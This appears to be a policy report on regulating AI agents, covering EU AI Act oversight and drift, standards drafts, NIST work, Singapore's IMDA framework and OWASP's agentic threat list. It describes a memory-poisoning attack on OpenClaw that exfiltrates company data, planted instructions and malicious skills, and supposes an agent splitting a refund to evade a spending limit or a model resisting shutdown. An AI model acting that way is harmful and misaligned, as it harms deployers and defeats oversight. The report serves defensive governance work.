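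The test above is a fair reply to the criticism about irreversible actions, because it moves the check to before the action. The criticism about deployers seems too pessimistic, at least for simple measures. If the provider's instructions require a person to approve every rejection, the deployer has to follow them. The difficulty is that the provider has to foresee which approvals will be needed in a workplace it has never seen.

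The requirement in Article 15 to resist outside interference may restrict agents' actions more than Article 14 does. Article 15 does not mention tools or permissions, but Nannini and colleagues infer that telling the model not to delete files cannot satisfy the requirement, because the model might delete them anyway. On their reading, the tool interface has to withhold the ability to delete, and an agent that summarises email would get permission to read the inbox but not to send messages.

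The EU AI Act describes adversarial examples as inputs designed to make a model err. An instruction planted through prompt injection fits that description well enough, although Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026), in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, object that the attacks listed in the Act, such as data poisoning and adversarial examples, are older and more discrete threats than prompt injection.

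### Accuracy and robustness in long tasks

Article 15 also requires "appropriate" accuracy and robustness, and providers must declare their accuracy figures. This works well for a system that sorts images, because a tester can compare its answers with a labelled set. Gardhouse and colleagues give the example of an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance while balancing efficiency, fairness and local priorities. No single allocation is correct, so an accuracy score means little. They also describe an Anthropic experiment in which its model Claude ran an office vending machine. The agent found suppliers and managed stock competently, but it repeatedly sold metal cubes below cost. Scoring each step separately could therefore give good results even though the business lost money.

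However, Article 15 does not limit accuracy to results on a labelled test. A provider could declare how often the agent completes whole tasks, or what share of its payments break the customer's policy. The housing agent's provider could at least report how often the agent gave help to someone who was not eligible. Such figures would not measure whether the allocation was fair, but they would be useful to a deployer.

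Robustness is a better match, as Gardhouse and colleagues accept, but they think the Act defines it too narrowly, around technical faults, backups and fail-safe plans. However, the Act's wording also covers errors that arise from interaction with people or other systems, and it mentions backups as something a solution "may include". A court could read it to cover an agent that customers persuade to give unreasonable discounts.

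Testing is the harder problem. Nannini and colleagues point out that an agent with *k* tools can produce up to *kⁿ* different sequences over *n* steps. Over six steps, that is a million sequences with ten tools and 729 with three. Nobody can test every path of a capable agent before sale, but the provider still has to show that the agent's behaviour stays within the range the provider assessed. Giving the agent fewer tools can make this much easier, although the Act does not require it.

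Article 9 on risk management partly fills this gap by requiring the provider to keep looking for risks throughout the system's life. Gardhouse and colleagues stress that it covers only risks that design, development or technical information can reasonably reduce, which may exclude harms that emerge unexpectedly in use. But removing a tool or adding an approval step is a design measure, so this restriction matters less for limits on an agent's actions than for other safeguards.

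### When does drift become a substantial modification?

The Act's rules on modified systems do not clearly cover behavioural drift, in which an agent's behaviour changes although nobody has updated its software or given it a new purpose. For example, a recruitment agent that records which candidates recruiters choose might, after six months, rank graduates of two universities higher than it did at launch.

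Nannini and colleagues distinguish three situations. If the provider assessed beforehand how the agent chooses among documented tools or adapts within one session, that behaviour is part of the approved design. If the provider retrains the model on data from use without planning for it, that may be a substantial modification and require a new assessment. The difficult situation is when the agent's behaviour drifts gradually through lasting memory or unforeseen combinations of tools.

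Part of the difficulty comes from older product law. The Commission's *Blue Guide* to EU product rules treats a software update as creating a new product if the update changes the product's functions or performance in a way the original risk assessment did not anticipate, the hazard has changed or grown, and someone then supplies the modified product or puts it into service. When an agent's behaviour drifts, there is no update to examine and nobody supplies the product again. Nannini and colleagues call this mismatch the deepest structural tension in the current framework.

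The AI Act's own definition is more flexible. It refers to an unplanned "change" that affects compliance or the assessed purpose, and such a change can be slow or sudden. It is still hard to tell when a slow change took place and who is responsible for it. Article 25 makes a company the new provider if it substantially modifies a high-risk system, but in the recruitment example the employer supplied the data and the provider built the memory, so it is hard to say that anyone modified the system.

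Providers can avoid some of this. Article 43(4) exempts changes to a learning system that the provider defined and documented in its first assessment. A provider could also clear the agent's memory after each vacancy and keep the model version and tool list fixed, so that any later change is a deliberate, dated update. This would make the agent less adaptable, but that may be worth it for recruitment. When Nannini and colleagues wrote, the Commission had not said whether drift counts as foreseen if the provider set its bounds but could not predict its course. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, includes a case in which agentic capabilities are added to a general-purpose system.

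### Can an agent with untraceable drift comply?

Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent cannot lawfully go on the EU market if nobody can trace how its behaviour drifts. A provider has to show that its system stays within the behaviour it assessed. If the provider cannot detect or describe the drift, it cannot know whether the agent is still within those limits, so it cannot show that the agent meets the requirements on oversight, logging, accuracy and robustness.

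The claim concerns only high-risk systems, and it leaves room for an agent to change as long as its provider can follow the changes. It is convincing when the provider keeps no usable record of the agent's memory and tools, particularly since Article 15 requires consistent performance throughout a system's life. It is weaker when the provider monitors carefully but imperfectly. In the same work, Nannini and colleagues write that providers need not have solved these engineering problems before sale, only addressed them as far as the requirements demand. They also report that no published tools can adequately evaluate drift in multi-agent systems. Read strictly, the claim would therefore keep every high-risk multi-agent system off the market, whereas the milder statement would allow some of them to be sold.

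The paper was premature in describing the essential requirements as "already binding" and its conclusion as the current legal position. In April 2026, the high-risk duties were not due to apply until August, and the paper's own account of its method says that the requirements bind systems marketed after the applicable dates. The July amendment then moved those dates to December 2027 and August 2028. In December 2026, a company that sells a recruitment agent with untraceable drift does not breach the Act's high-risk requirements, because they do not yet apply. The technical half of the argument still holds as a forecast of what such a company will be unable to show once the requirements apply.

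Gardhouse and colleagues record that legislators replaced a paragraph of Article 10 on the use of sensitive personal data to detect bias, although Nannini and colleagues had also expected the amendment to leave the essential requirements unchanged. The change is small for agents, but it shows that legislators can revise these requirements before they apply.

Systems already on the market are exempt until their design changes significantly. This exemption could prolong the gap, because drift can change an agent's behaviour without changing its design. As worded, the exemption could still cover an agent whose behaviour had drifted a long way. Data protection law would still apply to any personal data stored in the agent's memory.

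### Tool use in the model rules

The Act's rules for models take some account of tool use. The European Commission can weigh autonomy and tool use when it designates a model as posing systemic risk, and the voluntary Code of Practice covers agentic use. The Code requires every signatory with a systemic-risk model to examine four risks: loss of control, cyber-attacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

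Gardhouse and colleagues regard these duties as the Act's most significant response to unreliable agents. But they object that the Code lists evasion of human oversight as a source of risk without describing an oversight protocol or emergency stop for agents. The model rules therefore treat tool use as evidence of how dangerous a model might be, while someone else has to decide which tools a particular agent gets and what it may do with them.

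### Divided responsibility

That decision usually involves several companies. The model provider knows how the model behaves in tests but not which tools a customer will connect. The system provider chooses the tools, while the deployer grants permissions and sees the results. Gardhouse and colleagues call this a "many-hands problem". The Act requires a model provider to give companies that build on its model a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limits, but it does not specify how much detail to include, so a few general warnings might be enough. The provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident once it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or the reasonable likelihood of one. Either can be hard to establish when the harm came from a combination of model, tool and settings.

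The provider of a high-risk system is responsible for all of it, including, as Nannini and colleagues stress, risks that the model's documentation does not disclose. A defender of the Act can point out that manufacturers of cars and medical devices also rely on parts they did not make. The comparison fails if the provider can't get the information it needs, because it can do little about risks it doesn't know about.

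The clearest gap in the Act's coverage is the companies that run outside tools. An address-checking service or a payment interface may be neither a model nor an AI system, and the Act then barely applies to its operator. The supplier agreements that the Act requires for high-risk systems cannot cover a tool that the agent finds in an online directory mid-task. The Act's recitals only encourage such suppliers to cooperate. A cautious provider would limit the agent to a list of tools set in advance, and for high-risk uses it is hard to see how else it could vouch for the system it assessed.

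### Occasional checks by regulators

Regulators do not approve most AI systems before sale, and afterwards they rely on reports, complaints and inspections. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that reports filed before launch may be accurate at the time but fail to describe what an agent does months later.

The Act divides oversight between companies and regulators. Providers of high-risk systems will have to monitor them after sale, and deployers will have to keep logs. National authorities can demand documents, carry out unannounced inspections and examine a system that its provider has classed as not high-risk. A regulator probably should not watch every agent continuously, because an agent's logs may contain customers' messages and employees' files.

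The AI Office's limited capacity is the more serious weakness, and rewriting the Act would not fix it. According to figures collected by Gardhouse and colleagues, the Office had about 125 staff across all its work in late 2025, against a target of 140. The independent experts who led the drafting of the Code wanted 100 people in the Office's safety unit alone and 200 to implement the Act. METR, a private organisation that evaluates mainly the agentic risks of advanced models, employed 30. Senior technical staff at the AI Office earned the equivalent of $52,000 to $109,000, while the UK's AI Security Institute paid $126,000 to $175,000.

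### Proposals for reform

The European Commission is preparing guidelines on Article 25 and plans others on complying with the high-risk requirements. It has also included the evaluation of agents' safety and security in a call for tenders. These steps do not change the text of the Act.

Gardhouse and Oueslati want the forthcoming harmonised standards to explain explicitly how human oversight works for an autonomous agent, how to manage personal data that an agent collects continuously, and how to judge an agent's performance on tasks with no clear right answer. They also want the AI Office to tell model providers which agentic uses they have to foresee, what counts as adequate protection against loss of control, and who must deal with harms that arise only when several agents interact.

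In the longer article with Kolt, Gardhouse and colleagues put more weight on institutions. They propose that the AI Office or another central body pool the information the Act already produces, and that regulators get an ongoing view of how agents behave. They also consider the approach of California and New York, whose laws on advanced AI place duties on large developers. This approach avoids arguments about intended purpose, but does not cover a small company with a powerful agent.

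Nannini and colleagues focus on systems that change after they are sold. They want criteria for when a changed system needs a new assessment, and monitoring that feeds into periodic reviews so that providers need not repeat the full certification. They also argue that the Commission should use its power to update the assessment procedures before disputes arise, and that test schemes run by national authorities should supply evidence to standards writers. They leave open whether Article 14 needs amending to allow supervision by audit instead of approval at each step.

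These proposals would clarify how providers assess agents and how authorities check them. None would add a list of permitted actions to the Act, even though two of the three come from its critics.

### What the Act leaves open about actions

Outside the banned practices, the Act does not specify which tools an agent may have or which calls it may make. It sets no amount of money, number of records or degree of irreversibility above which a person must approve an action. The main exception is the two-person check on biometric matches. Providers of high-risk systems will have to set such limits where their risk assessments show a need, and justify them to any authority that asks. There is no rule on how much gradual change invalidates those assessments.

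For other agents, the Act does not require the provider or deployer to set approval limits, log actions or build in a way to stop the agent. The shop therefore decides whether its agent may refund €200 without asking, and this will still be the case after December 2027.

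## Why is there no agent standard yet, and what is being written?

There is no European standard for AI agents mainly because nobody has requested one. The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Since the Act has no category for agents, the drafts deal with risk management, logging, human oversight and cybersecurity for AI systems in general. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, lists the major projects of the European and international AI committees as of July 2026, and none of the project titles mentions agents.

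The United States has a programme specifically for agents, run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. So far the programme has produced mostly plans, consultations and drafts.

### From the Commission's request to the Official Journal

A harmonised standard for the AI Act normally goes through seven steps:

1. The Commission sends CEN and CENELEC a formal request. It first did so for AI in 2023 and revised the request in 2025.
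2. Their joint committee on AI, called JTC 21, writes a draft, which carries the prefix "prEN".
3. The Commission has the draft assessed against the Act.
4. In a public enquiry, the national standards bodies of 34 countries collect comments and vote.
5. The same bodies hold a formal vote on the final text.
6. CEN and CENELEC publish the standard with the prefix "EN".
7. The Commission reviews the published text. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it submits the standard for citation in the Official Journal if the text accurately reflects the law.

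A provider that follows a standard gets the presumption of conformity only after this citation. The European Commission explains in its request that the presumption applies only to the requirements the standard covers. Until a standard is cited, the provider of a recruitment agent has to argue from the wording of Article 12 that its logs are good enough. After that, it can show that it followed the standard, and an authority that disagrees needs evidence that the system still breaks the law.

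Kroet (2025), in *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act*, reported in April that CEN and CENELEC were behind schedule on standards for the AI Act and expected to finish in 2026. That October they shortened the procedure. Under CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a draft that gets a positive result in the enquiry can skip the formal vote, and the committee deals with any comments in the next version. Nannini and colleagues report that this applies to the six most delayed drafts, with a target of the fourth quarter of 2026.

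### Where the drafts stand in December 2026

One of the standards that matter for agents is finished. For the other four, the last recorded stage is the public enquiry.

| Standard | Subject | Last recorded stage |
|---|---|---|
| **EN 18286** | Quality management | Adopted 12 July 2026; cited in the Official Journal 14 October 2026 |
| **prEN 18228** | Risk management | Enquiry, from May 2026 |
| **prEN 18229-1** | Logging | Enquiry, from 28 May 2026; forecast for 30 May 2027 |
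| **prEN 18229-3** | Human oversight | Enquiry; German comment period closed 7 October 2026 |
| **prEN 18282** | Cyber-security | Enquiry, from 7 May 2026; forecast for 12 January 2027 |

The dates for EN 18286 come from Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The two forecasts are rough and come from a commercial catalogue (iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*). In iTeh Standards' *prEN 18286*, the same catalogue once forecast the quality standard for 31 January 2027, a date more than six months after its actual adoption. The status of the risk draft is also a little unclear. DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the German standards body's catalogue entry, marks the German edition as withdrawn, which doesn't necessarily mean that work on the European draft has stopped.

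If the forecasts are right, CEN and CENELEC will miss their target for at least logging and cyber-security, but they may still be in time for the law. The Commission cited EN 18286 in the Official Journal three months after its adoption. At that pace, a logging standard published at the end of May 2027 would be cited by about the end of August, three months before the high-risk duties for Annex III uses begin.

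### What the texts would mean for an agent

EN 18286 describes the quality management system that Article 17 requires of providers of high-risk systems. It covers a provider's governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says the standard "changes everything", which seems overstated, at least for agents. A provider might use the standard's procedures to decide who approves a new tool, but the provider still chooses which tools to allow.

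The risk draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), comes closer to addressing limits but leaves providers to set them. Under its scope clause, providers must set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but the draft specifies no acceptable levels. Damage to property counts only when it can affect people's health, safety or fundamental rights, so a provider following the draft would have no reason to treat the deletion of a customer database as a harm unless it could affect people in one of these ways. Foreseeable misuse does include misuse that results from interaction with other AI systems, which is relevant when agents deal with each other. Nannini and colleagues add that the provider must consider the system's autonomy and adaptiveness when identifying risks.

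The committee has split prEN 18229-1, so older documents may describe its previous scope. In January 2026 it covered logging, transparency and human oversight. Part 1 now covers only logging, and the other two subjects have their own parts.

The logging draft could help with behavioural drift. It defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct, from the logs, whether the system was still operating like the version its provider put on the market and within its intended purpose. Providers would have to log events that may indicate a substantial modification. Where harm would be irreversible, they would have to keep the logs long enough to identify the harm and trace its source. But the draft's introductory examples of events, such as sensor readings, processor use and changes in prediction accuracy, don't include tool calls. A provider could reasonably log tool calls anyway, and it is hard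 to see how an agent's behaviour could be traced without them.

The contents list in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) shows how the committee approaches human oversight. Several headings address doubts that Gardhouse and colleagues raised about Article 14, such as which measures a deployer may carry out, what happens when a person can't intervene in real time, and how a system moves to a safe state. The draft also includes testing for automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system too much. Its three categories of oversight are retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. None is named for approval before an action, which irreversible actions may require, except that a separate heading covers technically preventing unreviewed results in remote biometric identification. Approval checkpoints may fit under alerts, but a provider of agents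 would want the final text to be explicit.

The cyber-security draft is written for high-risk systems, though providers of other systems can use it. Its definitions cover prompt injection through planted text and through instructions the attacker gives the system directly. Data poisoning and other established attacks each have subsections on prevention, detection and response. Threats to generative AI take up about one page in a draft of more than fifty.

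The draft also leaves out conventional security for the surrounding infrastructure, which probably includes much of the account and permission management that determines what an agent can access. Nannini and colleagues argue that any standard on this part of Article 15 would logically have to address the privileges of systems that call tools, and they report that the cyber-security draft identifies open-ended code execution as a risk. Their account is based on the January working documents, and the committee could still change the text after the enquiry.

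### ISO/IEC 42001 and the international drafts

ISO and IEC, the international standards organisations, published ISO/IEC 42001 on AI management systems in 2023. Companies can be certified to it, but the certificate does not show compliance with the AI Act. Only a standard cited in the Official Journal gives the presumption of conformity, and EN 18286 was the first for the Act.

An auditor for ISO/IEC 42001 examines how an organisation manages its AI, including its policies, responsibilities and handling of risk, whereas the Act's high-risk requirements apply to a particular system and protect the people it affects. A company could therefore hold a valid certificate and still sell a recruitment agent whose logs do not meet Article 12. The certificate is still useful, because a company that has earned it probably knows which AI systems it runs and who is responsible for them.

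Four other international projects are relevant to agents, but none would limit what agents may do. ISO/IEC 24970, on logging, is the most closely tied to EU law, because prEN 18229-1 relies on it. Smith explains in *AI regulation, standards and reality* that ISO supplies the technical specification under a long-standing cooperation agreement, and CEN adds what European regulation needs. ISO/IEC 42105 would give guidance on human oversight. Both projects were still in development in July 2026.

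ISO/IEC 27090 would give guidance on security threats to AI systems. The European cyber-security draft already uses definitions from it, and in May 2026 cited it as a draft. ISO/IEC 22989 is the existing vocabulary of AI terms. It defines an AI agent, roughly, as an automated entity that responds to its environment and acts towards goals, which is broad enough to include a robot vacuum cleaner. An amendment is meant to add terms for generative AI. Shared terms would help committees understand each other, but they wouldn't set limits on what an agent may do, such as whether a shop's agent may pay a €200 refund.

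### NIST's programme for agents

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. According to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), it covers industry-led standards and US leadership in international bodies, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity. The aims are partly commercial. NIST's programme page, *AI Agent Standards Initiative*, mentions "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier" alongside security. Neither source includes a commitment to list the actions that agents may or may not take.

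The programme began with consultations. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) gives the deadlines: 9 March for comments on securing agents, 20 March for submissions to listening sessions on barriers to adopting AI, and 2 April for comments on a concept paper about agent identity and authorisation. The concept paper covers how an organisation can tell which agent is acting, for whom and with what permissions. It proposes further work and contains no requirements.

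*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), published on 27 October, is the second post in a NIST blog series on agent identity, authentication and authorisation. On 9 November, NIST released a draft of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), a taxonomy of attacks on AI and ways to reduce them, which is meant to give later standards a common language. Comments on the draft are due by 18 December. Neither document is binding, since the post is advice and the taxonomy is still a draft.

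NIST's planned control overlays could become the most useful part of this work for setting limits on agents. NIST already maintains a large catalogue of security controls, including least privilege and audit logging. An overlay selects controls from the catalogue and adapts them to one kind of system. NIST has proposed overlays for single agents and for groups of agents. Until it finishes them, an organisation can apply the general catalogue but has to work out for itself how to interpret controls such as least privilege for an agent whose task changes halfway through.

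Voluntary documents like these can gain force later. Pillsbury advises financial institutions to take part early because the resulting standards may influence procurement requirements and supervisors' actions.

### Why protocols don't settle the question

Some standards for agents already exist as shared technical conventions. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in 2024, standardises how an AI application connects to tools. A tool server lists each tool's name, description and required inputs, and the application calls the tools in a set format. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google released in 2025, standardises how agents find each other and hand over tasks.

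In the shop with the cracked kettle, MCP would determine how the agent learns that a refund tool exists and that it needs an order number and an amount. The shop could write a maximum of €50 into the description of the amount, but the protocol does not supply that figure and has no rule against ten refunds of €45 in a row. A tool's supplier can label it as destructive, but under the MCP specification, applications are not to trust such labels unless they trust the server. Similarly, a protocol can carry proof that an agent has permission to use an account, but somebody must first decide whether to grant it.

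Common protocols may make limits more urgent. When every tool connects in the same way, adding one takes minutes, so the range of actions open to an agent can grow faster than anyone reviews it.

### What explains the delay

The lack of an agreed definition of "agent" only partly explains why there is no standard yet. A committee could avoid deciding what counts as an agent by writing rules for any AI system that makes tool calls.

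Weak test methods are a more serious obstacle. For a standard to work, two assessors examining the same system should reach the same verdict. They could probably agree on whether a log records every tool call. They would find it much harder to agree on whether an agent will stay within its assessed behaviour, given the number of possible action sequences and the lack of tools for evaluating drift in multi-agent systems.

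The technology has also changed faster than the committees have worked. MCP did not exist when the Commission made its first request. Nannini and colleagues note that the main surveys of attacks on agents appeared after the cyber-security standard's drafting cycle, and that its working documents did not yet reflect them.

Slow procedure accounts for part of the delay, but perhaps not at the final stage, which CEN and CENELEC chose to shorten by skipping a formal vote. The Commission made its first request in 2023, and the enquiry on EN 18286 did not open until October 2025, more than two years later. The standard was adopted less than nine months after the enquiry opened.

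The Commission's request did not include an agent standard, so none of this would have produced one even if it had gone well. CEN and CENELEC have publicly acknowledged that agents pose distinct compliance problems, which they intend to handle within technology-neutral standards. The Future Society, a think tank that Nannini and colleagues cite, concluded that the standards would probably not fully address the risks from agents. The drafts' thin treatment of tools and prior approval supports that view, although a committee could fix both without a new request.

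### The case against hurrying

A premature standard could also do harm, because providers who follow it are presumed to conform with the law. Suppose a 2025 standard had accepted a click on "approve" before each payment as adequate oversight. Providers would have built the button, and assessors would have checked that it was there. If people then turned out to click without reading, providers could still have relied on the standard until the committee revised it.

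The faster procedure makes this more likely, since CEN and CENELEC can now publish a text and leave objections to it for the next version. The law firm CMS reports that several committee members warned of damage to consensus and serious unintended consequences. Outsiders also find it hard to see who shaped a draft. According to the European Ombudsman, the Commission told a complainant that the committee shares its minutes and participant lists only with participants. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) followed on 27 November. Reading a draft can also cost money. DIN, for example, charges at least €105.20 for the one on human oversight.

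The current drafts are less exposed to this danger than a list of permitted actions would be. The risk draft lets the provider decide what levels of risk are acceptable, and the cyber-security draft allows alternative measures if the prescribed techniques are not reasonably attainable and the provider can justify its choice. The drawback is that two providers can follow the same standard and give their agents very different powers.

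Waiting for a standard also has a drawback, because the default settings of popular products become normal practice in the meantime, without any public enquiry. It is probably most sensible to standardise terms and logs first. Assessors can check logs with existing methods, and the records would provide evidence for later rules on approval and permissions. Spending limits and similar thresholds depend so much on the business that a committee may never be the right body to set them.

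## What do the voluntary frameworks for agents propose?

Governments, security groups and AI companies have published advice on agents while the standards committees work. Much of it recommends withholding tools the agent does not need, making a named person responsible, keeping logs, and requiring approval before an irreversible action. Singapore's framework is the most detailed. There is no good evidence yet that any of these documents has reduced harm, and most developers publish too little about their agents for outsiders to tell whether they follow the advice.

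Many of the ideas appeared in an OpenAI white paper, *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit, Agarwal, Brundage and colleagues, 2023). It proposed seven practices: check that an agent suits the task, restrict its actions and require approval for some of them, give it cautious defaults, make its activity readable to users, monitor it automatically, make the agent traceable to someone, and keep the ability to switch it off. Shavit and colleagues also wanted at least one person or organisation to be accountable for every direct harm an agent causes. They were tentative about the details and listed open questions under each practice.

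### Singapore's framework

Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, launched IMDA's framework at Davos on 22 January 2026. According to MDDI, the framework is for any organisation that wants to deploy agents, whether it builds or buys them. IMDA published version 1.5 on 20 May and updated it on 5 June. The framework has four parts, which organisations should keep revisiting. For example, they should reassess the risks if monitoring detects an anomaly.

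The first part covers assessing and limiting risks before deployment. An organisation asks whether the task needs an agent, since software with fixed rules does some jobs better. It then looks at what would make a failure worse, such as access to sensitive data or actions that are hard to reverse. An agent can rebook a meeting it scheduled for the wrong day, but an email to an outsider or a signed contract is much harder to take back. Complex tasks and exposure to untrusted websites make a failure more likely.

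Next, the organisation sets limits. IMDA recommends giving the agent least privilege, having it follow a set procedure where one exists, and keeping a way to take it offline. Each agent should have its own identity, tied to a person, department or supervising agent. As a rule of thumb, people should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have. If an employee at the shop with the cracked kettle may refund no more than €100, she could not authorise an agent to refund €200. The framework includes examples of companies that sort actions into risk tiers, but it sets no amounts. Each organisation decides whether the remaining risk is tolerable.

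The second part makes people accountable. In IMDA's illustration, senior managers decide what agents may be used for and which data they may access. Product teams build, test and monitor the agents, security teams set baseline protections and run mock attacks, and users follow the policies and report faults. PwC Singapore divides the work similarly for a system that drafts parts of internal reports. One person is accountable for the whole use case, a risk team advises on controls, a technical team maintains the system, and subject specialists approve each draft. The second part also covers when an agent must stop for human approval.

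Responsibility is harder to settle when other companies supply the model or the tools. IMDA tells organisations to cover security and data protection in their contracts and to ask vendors for features such as logs of tool calls. If a vendor can't provide them, the organisation should consider another product or a narrower use. This is sensible advice for a bank, but a small shop has little power to negotiate with a large software company, so it may only be able to choose the narrower use.

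The third part covers technical controls. IMDA prefers fixed limits in the software to instructions in the prompt, as Nannini and colleagues do in their reading of Article 15. It makes an exception for risks that are hard to define in rules, such as harmful content, where another model may be better at spotting the problem.

Before deployment, organisations should test all the steps an agent takes as well as its final answer, and run each test several times. The consultancy Knovel, for example, tested whether an internal agent at the property company City Developments leaked data between departments. Its testers used seven accounts with different access rights across four business areas and asked indirect questions, such as a property user asking about a hotel's revenue. Google and three Singapore agencies tested agents that operate a computer through its screen. An agent that helped people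 apply for social assistance often included personal details the application did not need. In tests of chatbot safety, planted instructions sometimes sent the agent to arbitrary web addresses.

No test covers every situation an agent will encounter, so IMDA also recommends a gradual launch. GovTech, the government's technology agency, first gave agentic coding assistants only to its own staff, for use on lower-risk systems and without connections to outside tool servers. It is now extending them to other agencies, and later to contractors, with central logging and a list of approved servers.

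The last part concerns end users. Customers should know that they are dealing with an agent, what it may do and whom to contact if it goes wrong. Employees who work with agents also need training in common failures. IMDA also warns that staff may forget how to do the work themselves. If the shop's agent handles every refund for two years, its staff may not remember the procedure when the agent breaks down.

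### What changed in version 1.5

More than 60 companies commented on the first version of IMDA's framework, and many of the resulting changes deal with complexity. IMDA added a discussion of how agents in a group can work against each other even if each does its job. For example, a support agent might offer refunds to close complaints quickly while a revenue-protection agent blocks refunds above a threshold. Agents can also multiply until nobody has a full list of them, which is a reason to issue their identities from one central system.

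The new version counts system complexity and dependence on outside vendors as risk factors, distinguishes companies that supply agent platforms from those that build agents on them, and suggests more ways to detect automation bias. It also adds advice on managing changes. Organisations should define in advance what triggers a review, such as a new model, a modified tool or unusual behaviour. A reworded prompt may need only a light check, while a new model may need a full one.

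This is more practical than anything the AI Act offers on behavioural drift. A company that follows it does not have to decide whether a slow change counts as a "modification", because unusual behaviour triggers a review once somebody notices it, even if nobody has updated anything.

The contributors included Google, Microsoft, Tencent and Workday, which all sell agents or software for building them. They know how these systems fail, but they have a commercial interest in rules that don't slow adoption. IMDA shares some of that interest, because one of the framework's aims is to help organisations adopt agents with more confidence.

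### The OpenClaw case

IMDA's *Case Study* (2026), published on 14 May, applies the framework's general advice to a real product, OpenClaw. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that acts as a personal assistant and takes instructions through apps such as WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack. It started as a hobby project and spread very quickly after its release in November 2025.

By default, OpenClaw runs without a sandbox and can read any file that the person who installed it can read, including the access keys it stores. It may also take instructions from anyone in a shared Slack channel. By late April 2026, a public database listed more than 400 security flaws related to OpenClaw, over 100 of them high severity and over 10 critical. Users can download add-ons called skills from a public marketplace, where a security firm counted 341 malicious skills on 1 February and 824 by 16 February.

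IMDA describes how an attacker could exploit OpenClaw's long-term memory by planting two instructions at different times. One tells the agent to gather all relevant data in one place when it prepares financial reports, and the other tells it to copy any such collection to an external backup. Each looks reasonable on its own, but when the agent next prepares a financial report, it sends the company's data to the attacker.

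IMDA advises against using the open-source version in critical systems or for financial transactions, which would rule it out for the shop's refunds. For other work, it recommends several agents with narrow roles, running on a separate device or cloud account, instead of one agent with access to everything. High-stakes actions such as payments and deletions should wait for human approval, and the system should enforce this, because an agent may bypass or "forget" a prompt. The agent should also be unable to change its own logs or off switch.

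Users should then check that the limits work by asking the agent to do things it shouldn't be able to do. For example, they can tell it to "clean up the folder" and see whether it shows a preview and waits for approval before deleting anything. Users can also lose the logs, because OpenClaw by default keeps them in a temporary folder that empties at every restart.

This guidance is much more specific than a statute or a technology-neutral standard could be. It also came six months after OpenClaw's release, and following it takes more skill than many people who install a chat assistant will have. IMDA accepts that limiting a personal assistant's access involves a trade-off, since broad access is largely what makes it useful. It asks users to accept the risk deliberately, not by overlooking a default setting.

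In its *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw*, Singapore's Cyber Security Agency tells organisations to rebuild a compromised agent from a known clean state, since a restart may not be enough. According to People Matters, Chinese authorities told government agencies and state-owned companies in March 2026 to avoid installing OpenClaw on office devices.

### OWASP's list of threats

OWASP, a non-profit group best known for its list of common security flaws in websites, takes a different approach. Its Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which the security company NeuralTrust dates to 9 December 2025, names threats and leaves the choice of limits to the reader. The ten entries, which FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* and Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here* set out in part, are:

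1. Goal hijack: an attacker changes what the agent is trying to do, for example through prompt injection.
2. Tool misuse: the agent uses a tool it is allowed to use, but in a harmful way.
3. Identity and privilege abuse: someone exploits the agent's accounts or excessive permissions.
4. Supply chain vulnerabilities: an outside component, such as an OpenClaw skill, is malicious or faulty.
5. Unexpected code execution: the agent runs code that nobody meant it to run.
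6. Memory and context poisoning: false or hostile information stays in what the agent remembers.
7. Insecure communication between agents: an attacker reads, forges or alters their messages.
8. Cascading failures: one error spreads through connected systems.
9. Exploitation of human trust: people accept a harmful action because the agent seems reliable.
10. Rogue agents: an agent departs from its intended role.

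One threat can lead to another. Straiker's *OWASP Just Released Its First Top 10 for Agentic AI* describes a hijacked goal that leads to tool misuse and then to cascading failures, which people miss because they trust the agent's confident output. At the shop, a complaint with hidden instructions might cause the agent to refund a kettle that nobody bought. A second agent might then record a faulty product and order a replacement from the supplier. An employee might approve the order because the summary looks normal.

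OWASP also proposes a principle of "least agency". Aikido's *OWASP Top 10 Agentic Applications* explains that an agent should get only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. Least privilege limits what an agent can access, and least agency also limits how much it decides for itself. For example, an agent may need access to a payment system without needing to choose when to pay.

TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* stresses that the list comes from real incidents. That makes it a good checklist, but an incident shows only that an attack is possible, and the list doesn't show how often each attack happens. Several of the companies that explain the list also sell protection against the threats on it.

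### Microsoft's rules for its models and its customers

In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for the AI models it develops. The draft limits a model's behaviour, whatever tools a customer connects to it. *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (Bishop, 2026) reports that the draft bars the models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft also ranks human control above finishing a task, and a model should fail a task rather than work around the rules.

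That last rule matters for limits on an agent's actions. If a shop's agent may refund at most €50 at a time on its own and a customer is owed €200, a model that put finishing the task first could split the refund into four payments. A model that followed Microsoft's draft would stop and report that it couldn't complete the refund.

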